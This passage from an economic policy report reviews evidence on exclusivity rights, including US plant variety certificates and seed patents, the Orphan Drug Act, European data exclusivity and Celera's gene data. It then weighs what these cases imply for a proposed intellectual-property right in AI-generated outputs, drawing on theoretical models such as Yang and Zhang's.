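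The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 extended protection to crops that farmers grow from seed, such as wheat, soybeans and cotton. A breeder receives a certificate for a variety that is distinct, uniform and stable. A distinct variety differs physically from other protected varieties but need not be better than them. *Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act on Wheat Genetic Improvement* (Alston and Venner, 2000) mentions a soybean that apparently qualified because of its flower colour, and a 1994 Iowa trial that included the same soybean genotype under 30 names.

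Two exemptions weakened the certificate further. Other breeders could use a protected variety in their own breeding, and farmers could replant seed from their own harvest. Until Congress changed the law in 1994, farmers could also sell that seed to other farmers for planting.

Alston and Venner first looked for a change in research effort. The government issued 373 certificates for wheat varieties on applications filed between 1971 and 1995, about 70% of them for private varieties. But private investment in wheat breeding stayed small and flat, while public spending more than doubled in real terms between 1970 and 1993. The price of wheat seed should have risen if breeders were collecting more royalties. Instead, it stayed roughly constant in nominal terms from the mid-1970s, while the price of hybrid corn seed kept rising.

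In about 20,000 results from state field trials between 1950 and 1993, varieties with certificates yielded 0.63 bushels an acre less than others in spring wheat, where the average was 38 bushels, and 0.33 less in winter wheat, where it was 42. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yields on farms in 12 states showed no sign of a gain either. Private varieties nonetheless spread from 3% of American wheat land in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s. Alston and Venner conclude that the certificate served mainly as a marketing tool, but concede that yields might have grown even more slowly without it.

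Others dispute both halves of this finding. On investment, *But Are They Meritorious?* (Kolady and Lesser, 2007) cites a survey of seed companies in which private spending on cereal breeding rose from $8,000 in 1960 to $4.3 million in 1979. The two accounts are compatible if firms set up small programmes around 1970, some in anticipation of the Act, and then did not change their wheat budgets.

On yields, Kolady and Lesser object that state-wide weather data cannot capture local growing conditions. They used trials of soft white winter wheat in Washington State from 1994 to 2006, omitting 1995, and compared each variety with a standard one grown at the same site in the same year. Protected varieties yielded about 2% more, a small but statistically significant gain. Private varieties did no better than public ones. Kolady and Lesser had called this comparison the stronger test because private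 breeders had hardly entered the field before the Act. The published version, *But are they Meritorious?* (2009), however, describes the private varieties as higher yielding.

The 2007 analysis adjusts for the year of each trial but not for the age of each variety. If protected varieties were newer on average, some of the 2% may reflect ordinary progress in breeding. Washington State University protected only 13 of its varieties, and it may have chosen the better ones. Either problem would make protection look more effective than it was.

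The largest gain from certificates comes from cotton. Naseem, Oehmke and Schimmelpfennig (2005), in *Does Plant Variety Intellectual Property Protection Improve Farm Productivity?*, found that protection led to more varieties and higher yields. Kolady and Lesser report that the data cover 14 states from 1950 to 2000 and that the net gain is 58.77 pounds an acre, close to a tenth of the American yield of a little over 600 pounds an acre around 2000. However, the share of land under protected varieties and their share of all varieties both had negative effects on yield. The total is positive only because yields grew faster over time where protected varieties covered more land, so anything else that sped up yield growth in those places, including the genetically modified cotton introduced in 1996, would inflate the figure.

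### Hybrids, saved seed and the patents of 1985

The strongest evidence that exclusivity raises investment in plants comes from utility patents, the ordinary patents that cover machines and drugs. In 1985 the US Patent and Trademark Office's appeals board ruled in *Ex parte Hibberd* that seeds and plants could receive them. A patent holder can forbid farmers to save seed and other breeders to use it, which the holder of a plant variety certificate could not do.

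Moscona (2026), in *Flowers of Invention*, uses the fact that some crops already had natural protection to study this ruling. A hybrid is a cross between two inbred parent lines, and its advantage depends on a particular combination of their genes. Each gene has a 50% chance of keeping that combination in the next generation. If 26 genes mattered, about one in 67 million seeds from the hybrid's harvest would match it. Farmers therefore buy new hybrid seed every year, and a competitor cannot reproduce the hybrid without the parent lines.

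Whether breeders can easily make hybrids depends largely on the structure of the crop's flowers. In corn, cucumbers and spinach the male and female parts grow in separate flowers, which makes controlled crossing easy. In wheat, barley and beans both parts are in the same flower, so the plant tends to fertilise itself, and commercial hybrids are rare. In 1982 American farmers planted more than 90% of their wheat land with saved seed, but only 5% of their corn land.

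Patents should therefore have mattered much more for wheat than for corn, and share prices support this. When a listed company received a utility patent on a plant, its shares gained about 0.35% relative to the market, or about 0.6% if the crop resists hybridisation. Variety certificates had no measurable effect on share prices.

The main test is a difference-in-differences comparison, from 1975 to 1995, of 113 crops, some that resist hybridisation and others that already had natural protection. Moscona counted new varieties from the government's list of every crop variety released, rather than counting patents. The two groups followed parallel trends before 1985. In the following ten years, releases in the newly protected crops rose by 119% relative to the others, or about 11 extra varieties for the average crop. Perennial crops, which farmers do not rebuy every season, had no detectable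 gain. Private research spending rose, but public spending did not. Yields rose by 10 to 11% relative to the comparison crops.

Farmers paid more for seed, but agricultural land values rose by about 7.4% in a county with average exposure to the newly patentable crops, so the better varieties were worth more than they cost. Profits rose mainly in counties with the largest farms.

The comparison measures a relative change, so some of it could reflect firms moving effort from one crop to another, although releases in the comparison crops did not fall. The yield estimate is only marginally significant in some versions, and the research data include private money only for projects that also had some public funding. Genetic engineering arrived in the same period, but modified seed reached farmers mostly after the study period, and the main result holds when Moscona accounts for crops that later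 had modified varieties.

Two results bear on automation. The patents did not change the number of scientists working on the protected crops, but they raised spending per scientist. Patents on harvesting machines for the same crops also increased, apparently because new machines and new varieties work well together. Exclusivity over seeds seems to have encouraged some mechanisation of harvesting. The study doesn't measure what happened to farm workers.

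Seed saving explains why a certificate adds little for wheat, and natural protection explains why a patent adds little for hybrid corn. But seed saving cannot explain why Naseem and colleagues found gains in cotton while Alston and Venner found none in wheat, because by Moscona's figures farmers also saved most of their cotton and soybean seed. More likely reasons are differences in method and the strength of public wheat breeding. In Washington, private firms entering the market had to compete with a university that had bred wheat since the 1890s. The firms aimed their varieties at the wetter districts, because farmers in dry ones tended to keep their own seed.

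Certificates are also hard to enforce, because the owner has to find out who is growing what across millions of acres, and lawsuits against customers are expensive and unpopular. After 1985 seed companies enforced patents with licence agreements and farm inspections, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Bowman v. Monsanto* that a farmer who grows new seed from patented soybeans infringes the patent. Australian wheat breeders avoid this problem by collecting a royalty on the grain when the farmer sells the harvest, so they earn as much from saved seed as from bought seed.

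### Mergers in the seed industry

*Some Effects of the U. S. Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970* (1984) records that by the early 1980s critics feared breeders' rights would concentrate the seed industry and narrow the genetic range of crops. Chemical, drug and oil companies had bought many seed firms in the previous decade. The 1970 Act may have encouraged these purchases, but it cannot explain deals such as Ciba-Geigy's 1974 purchase of Funk Seeds, because Funk's main business was hybrid corn, which could not receive a certificate under the Act until 1994.

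A larger wave of mergers followed the first genetically modified crops in 1996. Monsanto bought DeKalb and much of Asgrow, and DuPont bought Pioneer, the leading corn breeder. In 2017 and 2018 Dow merged with DuPont, whose seed business became Corteva, while ChemChina bought Syngenta and Bayer bought Monsanto. According to the US Department of Agriculture, Bayer and Corteva together made more than half of American retail sales of corn, soybean and cotton seed in 2018–20.

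Patents on traits fit this pattern better than variety rights do. A trait such as tolerance to a weedkiller can go into almost any variety of a crop, so its owner needs access to as many good varieties as possible, through licensing the trait to seed firms or buying the firms. Rival breeders need permission to use a patented trait, but the 1970 Act lets them breed from a protected variety. Concentration is also high in corn, where variety certificates never mattered much. In wheat, where certificates were the main form of protection and American farmers have grown almost no genetically modified seed, public breeders have remained important.

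This comparison covers only a few crops and does not measure the effect of patents. Modified seeds also need costly regulatory approval, which favours large firms, and several of the firms that bought seed companies already sold the weedkillers that their seeds tolerate. Moscona leaves the effect of patents on competition among seed companies for later work, but measures their effect on concentration among farms. In a county with average exposure, patents raised the share of revenue going to the largest farms by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift. Most of the decline in the number of American farms happened before 1985.

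Breeders now rely on patents much more than on certificates. The trade magazine Agri Marketing reports 5,010 utility patents, 5,137 plant patents and 2,028 certificates for new crop varieties between 2016 and 2020, more than double the rate of a decade earlier.

### When a new variety costs almost nothing

Breeding a wheat variety takes five to twelve years, and anyone can then grow more seed from it. Exclusive rights raised investment where development was slow, copying was easy and the right was strong enough to stop copying. An AI-generated picture is easy to copy but quick and cheap to make, so the seed evidence is more relevant to outputs that need expensive trials, such as a crop variety designed by AI. Even then, a right that arises when the output is generated, as Ukraine's does, would reward whoever generated the candidate variety, whether or not they paid for the trials.

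Plant rights have also involved a trade-off between raising investment and leaving others free to use protected varieties. The 1970 certificate let rivals breed from protected varieties and let farmers replant them. It probably did little harm to competition, and its measured benefits are small or disputed. The patents that raised investment removed both freedoms. The thin right that Bonadio and colleagues propose for AI output is closer to the certificate, or to the chip layout right, so the gains from seed patents are weak evidence of what it would achieve.

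AI models can produce variants quickly and at low cost, which would make some of the problems in these cases worse. A breeder needed several seasons to produce a soybean that differed from its parent only in flower colour, and this limited the number of trivial varieties. A model can produce ten thousand slightly different logos or molecules in an afternoon, so a test that required only distinctness would screen out very little.

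If rights in AI outputs covered only copying, firms would have little reason to stockpile them as chip makers stockpiled patents. If the rights also covered the same output produced independently, the firms with the lowest generation costs would have a reason to claim as much as possible before others did, and every firm with a valuable product would have a reason to claim outputs to protect itself from others' claims.

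## Drug exclusivity and the Celera gene data: cases where exclusivity changed behaviour

Medicines, like the seed crops where patents raised investment, are slow and expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Unlike those crops, they cannot be sold until a regulator has approved them on evidence from clinical trials, so a government can create exclusivity without a patent by telling the regulator to turn away copies for a set number of years. Studies of these rights contain some of the best evidence that tailored exclusivity can change what firms invest in. The case of Celera, a company that sequenced human genes by machine and controlled the results by contract, provides evidence that exclusivity can also affect the research other people go on to do.

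### The Orphan Drug Act

American companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before 1983. Some owned compounds that might have helped but did not develop them, either because they could not patent them or because sales to so few patients would not cover the cost of trials. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered seven years of exclusivity from the date of approval and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials (cut to a quarter from 2018). At first a company had to prove that its drug would be unprofitable, and few tried. A 1984 amendment made any drug for a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients eligible.

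Orphan exclusivity is narrow. It stops the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a rival's version of the same drug for the same disease, but a rival may sell a different drug, or the same drug for another disease. Genentech held it on its growth hormone from 1985, yet the FDA approved Eli Lilly's version in 1987 because the two molecules differed by a single amino acid.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, tested the Orphan Drug Act with a difference-in-differences comparison covering 1981 to 1994. It compared 1,023 diseases below the Act's 200,000-patient threshold with a control group of 148 uncommon diseases above it. Both groups came from a patient organisation's list that has hardly changed since the Act passed, so companies could not have added to it by inventing new rare diseases. Yin counted new clinical trials because they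 respond to a change in incentives years before approvals do.

After the Orphan Drug Act, new trials for rare diseases rose by 68% relative to the control group. The increase was 182% in the first three years and less than half that afterwards. For the rarest diseases, the increase largely faded, which Yin attributes to companies finishing drugs that they had shelved. It lasted for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but there were only nine of these, and the difference between them and the rarest diseases was not statistically significant.

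The data include only three years before the amended Act took effect, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster than those in the control group. They rose from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983, while the control group rose from 15 to 24. Some of the 68% increase may therefore continue an earlier trend. But in 1984 the rare-disease count rose to 38 while the control count fell to 22, which is hard to explain without the law. Yin also found that new trials fell by about 30% for six diseases, including AIDS, that outgrew the threshold and lost their orphan status.

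Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2003), cited by Yin, found that the variety of drugs grew more for rare diseases than for common ones after the Act. Both studies are evidence that the Act as a whole raised investment.

### How much was the exclusivity?

It is much less clear that the seven years of exclusivity raised investment. Yin left exclusivity out of the model, reasoning that it protects less than a patent and so did little for the vast majority of orphan drugs, which could be patented.

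Suppose trials cost $60 million and a drug for a small disease will earn $5 million a year until it is copied. If its patent has ten years left at approval, the company expects $50 million and abandons the drug. Seven years of orphan exclusivity do not help, because they end before the patent does. The tax credit reduces the cost to $30 million, and the company goes ahead. If the molecule has no patent, the credit alone is not enough, because a copier will soon take the market. Seven years of exclusivity would then bring in $35 million, enough to cover the remaining $30 million.

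Most orphan drugs resemble the patented one in this example. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, 2008) found that orphan exclusivity lengthened the combined protection from patents and exclusivity by an average of only 0.8 years for new orphan drugs approved between 1983 and 2007. The American figures are therefore mainly evidence for the tax credit's effect, except for drugs whose patents were missing or weak.

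Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, the published version of the trial analysis, argues that the tax credit did less for the smallest markets partly because it leaves a drug's revenue unchanged. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* reports that the profit-maximising price of a new orphan drug now appears to be higher than in 1983, which should make smaller markets worth entering. The chapter adds that very small patient groups and the growing share of drugs made from biological material have created markets that resemble natural monopolies, where a company may face little competition even after its exclusivity expires.

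### Common diseases divided into rare ones

The 200,000-patient threshold gave companies a reason to define diseases narrowly. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but the FDA granted orphan status to the drug Spheramine for the disease's late stages alone. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so a company can win approval for a small group of patients and later sell to a much larger one.

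Some of these subdivisions reflect real medical progress, because a drug may work only in patients with a particular mutation. To separate medical from financial motives, Yin looked at which diseases companies subdivided. Companies have no financial reason to subdivide a disease that is already rare, but a strong one if it is just above the threshold. The reason is weaker for a very common disease, since the company would forgo advertising to most of its patients. Trials for subdivisions were most common for diseases just above the threshold. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs several times as often as expected from the official number of patients.

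*R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) estimates that subdivisions of common diseases accounted for half of the research response to the Orphan Drug Act, and that about 10% of the work on those subdivisions would have gone ahead without it. The outright waste was therefore modest, but much of the money went to patients Congress had not had in mind.

### Europe's ten years

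The EU's Orphan Regulation, which took effect in 2000, relied much more on exclusivity. The EU could not offer its own tax credit because member states control income taxes, so the regulation gave ten years of exclusivity, along with lower fees and help with trial design. According to the consultancy Technopolis Group, the hope was to draw research into otherwise unattractive fields by letting companies protect their revenue for longer.

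By 2017 the EU had authorised 142 orphan medicines, according to the European Commission's *Joint evaluation of the Orphan and Paediatric Regulations* (2020). D'Atri (2020), a Commission official, summarises the findings in *Evaluation of the legislation on medicines for children and rare diseases* and reports that 18 to 24 of these medicines, or roughly one in seven, were directly attributable to the orphan regulation. Most of the others would probably have reached Europe anyway, though perhaps later and in fewer countries. Their owners could still claim ten years of exclusivity, so much of the exclusivity went to drugs that did not depend on it.

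The estimate of 18 to 24 is uncertain. Nobody had assessed the likely effects before the law passed, so the Commission's contractor had to estimate afterwards what would have happened without it. Its baseline was the medicines on the FDA's orphan list that Europe had authorised before the regulation took effect. The figure also measures only the effect of adding a European right to an existing American one. A company that had already paid for trials to enter the American market needed little further encouragement to sell in Europe, so exclusivity could still have a larger effect in the first country to offer it.

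The regulation did not direct research very well. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2020) concludes that companies tended to develop products in more profitable areas, where the number of treatments was already increasing. It questions whether ten years of exclusivity is justified for orphan drugs whose markets now resemble those of ordinary drugs. The law lets governments shorten the period for a commercially successful drug, but none has started the procedure because the required evidence is too hard to obtain. Thirteen medicines had authorisations for more than one orphan disease, each with its own exclusivity period.

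### What a year of protection is worth

A company that copies a medicine normally skips the clinical trials by showing that its product is equivalent to the original and relying on the results the first company submitted. Data exclusivity stops the regulator from accepting this shortcut for a set period, which in the EU has been ten years from approval for drugs submitted since November 2005. A copier can still enter the market by running its own trials, but it then loses most of the advantage of copying.

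*Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019) uses the overlap between data exclusivity and patents to estimate how companies respond to the length of protection. Losing a patent shortens protection by different amounts for different drugs. A European patent runs for 20 years from its application, with an extension for drugs that are slow to reach the market. A drug approved eight years after its patent application would normally have 15 years of patent protection left. If the patent is invalidated, the company still has ten years of data exclusivity, so it loses five years of protection. A drug approved after 15 years would have had only ten years of patent protection left, so its owner loses nothing.

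Gaessler and Wagner studied 2,788 projects, each a drug tested for one disease, whose patents were challenged at the European Patent Office during development. A company may defend a promising drug's patent more vigorously, which would distort a simple comparison of projects that kept their patents with projects that lost them. To avoid this, they used largely accidental differences in who sits on the panel that hears the challenge. The examiner who granted the patent is on the panel in about two thirds of cases, depending on which other examiners are available, and panels that include that examiner are less likely to revoke the patent.

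Losing one expected year of protection lowered a drug's chance of approval by 3.5 percentage points, about a ninth of the 30.5% average. A project's chance of entering its next stage of testing fell by 4.7 points, from 50.7%. The effect came mainly from projects that lost a patent before the expensive later trials, and from companies with many other drugs to turn to. This comparison does not involve tax treatment, so it is much better evidence about exclusivity than the studies of the Orphan Drug Act.

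The true effect on approval could plausibly lie anywhere between almost nothing and about 7 points. The comparison group is small, because the panels left every patent intact in only 329 projects. The study also covers only drugs already in development, so it can't measure how many projects companies never start because they expect too little protection. The rulings applied only in Europe, while many of the drugs were for sale worldwide, so a loss of protection everywhere would probably have had a larger effect.

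Longer protection does not always bring more research. Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, found that companies often hold several patents on one drug, and that these substantially delay generic copies but bring only minimal increases in the development of new drugs. This is compatible with Gaessler and Wagner's findings if timing matters. The companies in their study learned of a loss while they could still avoid most of the cost of trials. An additional patent may extend a drug's monopoly more than a decade after the company decided to develop it, too late to have much effect on that decision.

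Children's medicines are close to a test of data exclusivity without a patent. Since 2007, a company that develops an off-patent drug specifically for children has been able to get ten years of protection for that version. By 2018 there had been only six such authorisations, probably because exclusivity over the children's version does not stop anyone from selling the cheap adult version, which doctors can prescribe in smaller doses.

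*How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) reviewed the wider literature and found essentially no credible evidence on whether longer or broader patents encourage research. Gaessler and Wagner's study and Moscona's work on seed patents have since begun to provide such evidence.

### Celera's genes

Celera is the closest precedent for exclusive control over information that machines produce. Craig Venter launched the company in 1998 to sequence the human genome in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. Hundreds of machines read short fragments of DNA, and computers assembled them. Copyright did not cover the sequence, so Celera relied mainly on contracts.

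In 2001 Celera published a draft of the genome. It let academic researchers view the data but limited how much they could download and banned them from passing it on. Companies paid for subscriptions and needed a licence to build products on the data. The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online within a day or so, for anyone to use. It later sequenced the genes that Celera had reached first, and once it finished a gene, researchers could ignore Celera's terms for that gene. By the end of 2003 it had covered them all, so Celera controlled each gene for two years at most.

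Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, asked whether those two years affected later research. Scientists had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so comparing Celera's genes with all others would be misleading. Williams therefore compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that the public project sequenced that year. The two groups looked similar on characteristics that scientists could observe beforehand.

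The scientific outcomes were the number of publications linking a gene to a human trait or disease, and whether researchers had established any such link. The commercial outcome was whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene. Between 2001 and 2009, Celera's genes averaged about 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for the comparison genes. By 2009, diagnostic tests used about 3% of Celera's genes, against more than 5% of the comparison genes.

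Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased after the public project released their sequences. Comparing each gene with itself removes the effect of fixed differences between genes, such as one being of more medical interest than another. After adjustments, both approaches suggest that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

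The gap persisted for years after the data became free for anyone to use. One plausible reason is that each publication on a gene makes the next one easier, so the genes that scientists could study freely in 2001 stayed ahead. If so, even a short period of exclusivity over research inputs can do lasting harm.

The 20 to 30% fall in research on Celera's genes is relative to free genes, and some researchers may have moved from one to the other. In that case total research fell by less, although it still went to different genes than it would have otherwise. Williams also compares what happened with a world in which the same sequences had been public from the start, and that world might not have existed without Celera. Its entry led the public project to bring forward its completion date, and investors might not have funded the company if it had planned to give the data away. The study therefore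 measures the harm from exclusivity but not the benefit of getting the sequences sooner.

### Why gene patents had a different effect

Companies and universities also patented thousands of human genes before the Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in a case about Myriad Genetics, that naturally occurring DNA is not patentable. According to Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), earlier studies of other patents and Williams's work on Celera had suggested that intellectual property could reduce later innovation by 30% or more. Most of these studies measured intermediate steps such as citations rather than new products.

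Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the exact gene sequences in successful and failed American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would mix the effect of the patent with the promise of the gene. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes from successful applications with genes from failed ones. They also used the fact that an application's chances depend partly on which examiner reviews it, since some approve more applications than others. Both methods suggest that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

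Access to the information most likely explains why gene patents affected research differently from Celera's restrictions. Patent offices publish the sequences in applications, where anyone can read them. Academic scientists rarely checked for patents before starting an experiment, and owners rarely sued them. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could see the data, so the terms applied from the start of a project, even to researchers who would find nothing. A company that wanted to explore a hundred genes needed Celera's permission to start, whereas with patents it could explore them first and negotiate over the one that mattered.

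The comparison groups also differ. Sampat and Williams compare patents with failed applications, which may have discouraged others while they were pending. If patents and applications had the same effect, the study would find no difference between them. An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out harm in particular cases. Myriad, for example, used its patents to stop other laboratories from offering tests for hereditary breast cancer.

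This suggests that the design of a right in AI outputs matters as much as its existence. A right that required owners to publish what they claim, as patents do, might do little harm to research. If a firm could instead keep a large body of generated data behind a contract, even for only a year or two, the effect would be closer to that of Celera's restrictions. An output right without a register, such as Ukraine's, would not by itself make a firm disclose anything.

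### When exclusivity raised investment

The drug evidence is favourable to exclusivity because several conditions hold at once. The first is that testing a molecule costs much more than inventing it. European drug companies spend about 1.5% of revenue on basic research and about 15.5% on trials and approval, according to figures that Gaessler and Wagner cite. Companies can abandon a drug before paying most of the cost of testing it, so the expected length of protection affects what they do.

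Copying must also be cheap, and the originator must lack other adequate protection. Orphan exclusivity could matter a great deal for a molecule without a patent but added little for patented ones. Chip makers had little use for their layout right because imitators already faced long delays. Finally, the exclusivity has to cover the product's close substitutes, which it did not do for old drugs reformulated for children.

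A regulatory approval process is the condition that AI outputs most often lack. It identifies exactly which product the right covers and gives some proof that the owner paid for the trials. It also makes enforcement almost free, because the regulator declines to approve the copy. The owner of a protected picture or piece of code would instead have to find each copier and prove copying in court. Database owners and wheat breeders, who had no such process, found their rights hard to enforce.

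AI-designed drugs meet these conditions, but they may not need a new right. Data exclusivity goes to the company that obtains approval, whether a chemist or a model proposed the molecule. The United States gives five years to new chemical drugs and twelve to biological ones, even if nobody qualifies as the inventor for a patent. George and Walsh's concern that funders will hold back from AI-generated inventions is therefore less serious for medicines than for fields without such protection, such as new materials. Still, five years is much less than a patent usually provides. If Gaessler and Wagner's estimate holds for longer losses of protection, companies relying only on data exclusivity would abandon noticeably more drugs. Longer data exclusivity would address that problem more directly than a right over whatever a model generates, because it would reward the company that pays for the trials.

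Celera's data met two of the conditions, since they were expensive to produce and cheap to copy, but competitors did not need regulatory approval as drug makers do. A competitor was free to produce the same information independently, and Celera's control of each gene lasted only until the competitor did. A right against copying would leave the owner of most AI output in much the same position, since rivals can generate close substitutes.

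## Economic models of a right in AI outputs

Evidence from drugs and seeds suggests that exclusivity raises investment when a product is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Most AI output is cheap both to make and to copy, and no earlier right covered anything quite like it, so economists have relied on theory to predict the likely effects of an output right. In the main model, stronger protection moves production from people to machines, and the amount of new work it adds depends on how good the machines already are.

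### The fixed-cost test

Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel discuss whether AI works need protection to recover their fixed cost, the cost of the first copy. Their chapter appears in Lutes's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened. Reimers and Waldfogel argue that protection is worthwhile only if the extra works it brings about, allowing for their quality, are worth more than the access the public loses. If AI works cost little enough to make, people will make them without protection, and protecting them restricts access for almost no benefit. They say the size of the remaining fixed-cost problem is largely unstudied.

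The gain from exclusivity could be small when an AI system can write the program for $600. Suppose a few weeks' head start over imitators earns the producer a tenth of what exclusivity would. A program worth $100,000 with protection then earns $10,000 without it, and the producer writes it either way. Exclusivity changes the decision only for programs that would earn between $600 and $6,000 with protection, because the head start alone covers the cost of anything more valuable. When the program cost $60,000 to write, that range ran from $60,000 to $600,000. Buyers pay the higher price for every protected program, including those that would have been written anyway.

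Works in the narrow range may still be worth having. Nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed, so a few of the extra works will be hits, whereas if producers could predict success, the extra works would be the ones barely worth making. But Reimers and Waldfogel are unsure whether AI output varies enough to produce hits often. Cheap, formulaic AI work might instead crowd out the riskier human experiments that sometimes start a new genre.

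Digital music offers a partial test of the fixed-cost argument. File sharing weakened musicians' protection in practice and cut recorded music revenue in half, yet the production of new music did not fall. Digital tools had also made recording, distribution and promotion much cheaper. Bringing an album to market had traditionally cost roughly a million dollars, according to *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024). The episode is consistent with the idea that creative work needs less protection when it is cheaper to produce, but costs and protection changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

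The argument is weaker where most of the cost comes after the first draft. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that a studio may hesitate to film a script it cannot own, which they see as a reason to give AI-generated work some protection. Drugs are only a partial comparison, because a company that copies a drug avoids the trials, while a rival that takes an unprotected script still has to pay for its own film. Ordinary copyright would also cover everything the director, actors and crew contributed to the studio's film. Others argue that copyright would encourage people to edit and polish raw AI output. Elmahjub replies that copyright in the edits is enough, because protecting the whole would let a small human contribution take the machine's material out of the public domain.

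Reimers and Waldfogel also argue that protecting AI works would encourage people to make more of them, which would shift production from humans to AI even if total output hardly changed. They add that whether this shift is a loss depends on how much the public values the human works that AI works displace.

Such a rule also fails if nobody can tell AI works from human ones. The US Copyright Office relies on applicants to declare which parts a machine made, and they have reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from lying. Courts could ask for records of the creative process, though this would place some burden on honest creators. De Rassenfosse and colleagues add that refusing all protection encourages people to hide the machine's role, so governments know less about how creators use AI.

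### Who switches to AI as protection rises

Economic theory on generative AI and intellectual property remains limited, as Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, observe. The main model of protection for outputs comes from Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, which they revised in December 2025. Each creator in it has a skill x between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a work made by hand turns out well. Only works that turn out well have any value, which the model sets at 1. A creator who works by hand expects to earn

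βx − c_H

where β is the share of the work's value that the seller keeps and c_H is the cost of making it by hand. A creator who uses AI expects to earn

φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c_A − p

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the AI-made work turns out well. It depends on the quality of the AI model, X, and on the creator's own skill. λ measures how far the tool replaces that skill. The creator's own costs are c_A and the price of the tool is p. The strength of protection, φ, is the income an AI-generated work can earn as a share of what an equally good human work earns. Creators choose whichever method pays more, or make nothing if both would lose money.

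Suppose β is 0.8, c_H is 0.3, c_A is 0.1, λ is 0.5, X is 0.6 and the tool is free. These values are illustrative, not Yang and Zhang's own. The tool then raises the chance of making a good work for creators with skill below 0.6 and lowers it for those above. A creator with a skill of 0.2 goes from a 20% chance to 40%, while one with a skill of 0.9 drops from 90% to 75%. Using AI also cuts every creator's costs by 0.2. If skill is spread evenly, 1,000 creators would choose as follows.

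| Protection strength (φ) | Work by hand | Use AI | Make nothing | Good works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 625 | 0 | 375 | 430 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 167 | 233 | 496 |
| 0.6 | 386 | 614 | 0 | 590 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 550 |

At a protection strength of 0.3, about 17% of creators use AI and 60% work by hand. Of the 167 AI users, 142 would otherwise have made nothing and 25 have given up hand work. At a strength of 0.6, 61% use AI and 39% work by hand. Of the 447 additional AI users, 233 are newcomers and 214 have switched from hand work.

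Above a protection strength of about 0.42, everyone already makes something, so stronger protection only moves people from hand work to AI. Above about 0.94, nobody works by hand. Even the most skilled creator, who is certain to succeed by hand, earns 0.5 that way and 0.54 with AI, because AI's lower cost outweighs its one-in-five chance of failure. This shift to AI is why the number of good works falls as protection rises from 0.6 to 1, though in this example the cost savings are still worth more than the works lost.

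An AI quality of 0.6 looks low for the best text and code models of 2026. At 0.9, all 1,000 creators make something even when protection strength is only 0.3, and 453 of them use AI. Doubling protection strength to 0.6 raises the number of AI users to 743 but adds no new creators. It adds 44 good works, compared with 94 when AI quality was 0.6. As the tools improve, protection brings in less new work and mostly leads creators to switch from working by hand to using AI.

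A legislature cannot set φ directly. Unprotected works still earn something, for instance when a creator sells them straight to a publisher, so φ is above zero without any right. φ also depends on how quickly a work earns its money. If a song makes 70% of its lifetime income in three years, a three-year right that stopped every copy would give it a φ of at least 0.7. The thin right that Bonadio and colleagues propose would stop only literal copies, so φ would be lower where close imitations sell just as well. Protection seems to affect income, since Yang and Zhang cite a study in which prices for AI art projects on freelance platforms fell by about 32% after a US court ruled such art uncopyrightable.

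The model assumes that everyone who values a good work gets to use it, whatever the price, so protection affects only how much of the value the seller keeps. No one goes without the work, as 10,000 people did with the $10 program. The model therefore leaves out the main loss from protection in Reimers and Waldfogel's test, which makes protection look better than it is.

The model also assumes that income from hand-made work stays the same however many AI works appear and however cheap they are. Yang and Zhang defend this assumption by arguing that AI outputs usually transform the works they draw on and do not directly replace them. That is reasonable for some markets, but it means the model can't be used to determine whether an output right would help illustrators by making AI images more expensive or hurt them by making such images more common.

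### Training data and the next model

So far the quality of the AI model has been fixed. Yang and Zhang add a second period, in which a developer improves its model by training on more material. Good works that people made by hand in the first period count as training material, but AI-generated works do not.

Where plenty of unused older material exists, as Yang and Zhang suggest is true for video, the developer does not depend on new works, so protection can encourage it to invest. Each unit of model quality raises a user's expected income by φβλ, which in the example is 0.12 at a protection strength of 0.3 and 0.4 at full protection. Users who can earn more from a better model will pay more for it, and the developer can afford more training data. This effect disappears if the data are free as well as plentiful, because the developer uses as much as it can regardless of the level of protection.

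The result reverses when developers train only on new human works and pay nothing for them, a case Yang and Zhang consider increasingly relevant for text. Stronger protection still raises creators' income and the amount of AI-generated work in the first period. But it also leads people to make fewer works without AI, so the developer has less to train on and the next model is worse.

Yang and Zhang's numerical examples use a formula in which each extra batch of data closes part of the remaining gap to a perfect model:

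X₂ = 1 − (1 − X₁)e^(−kQ)

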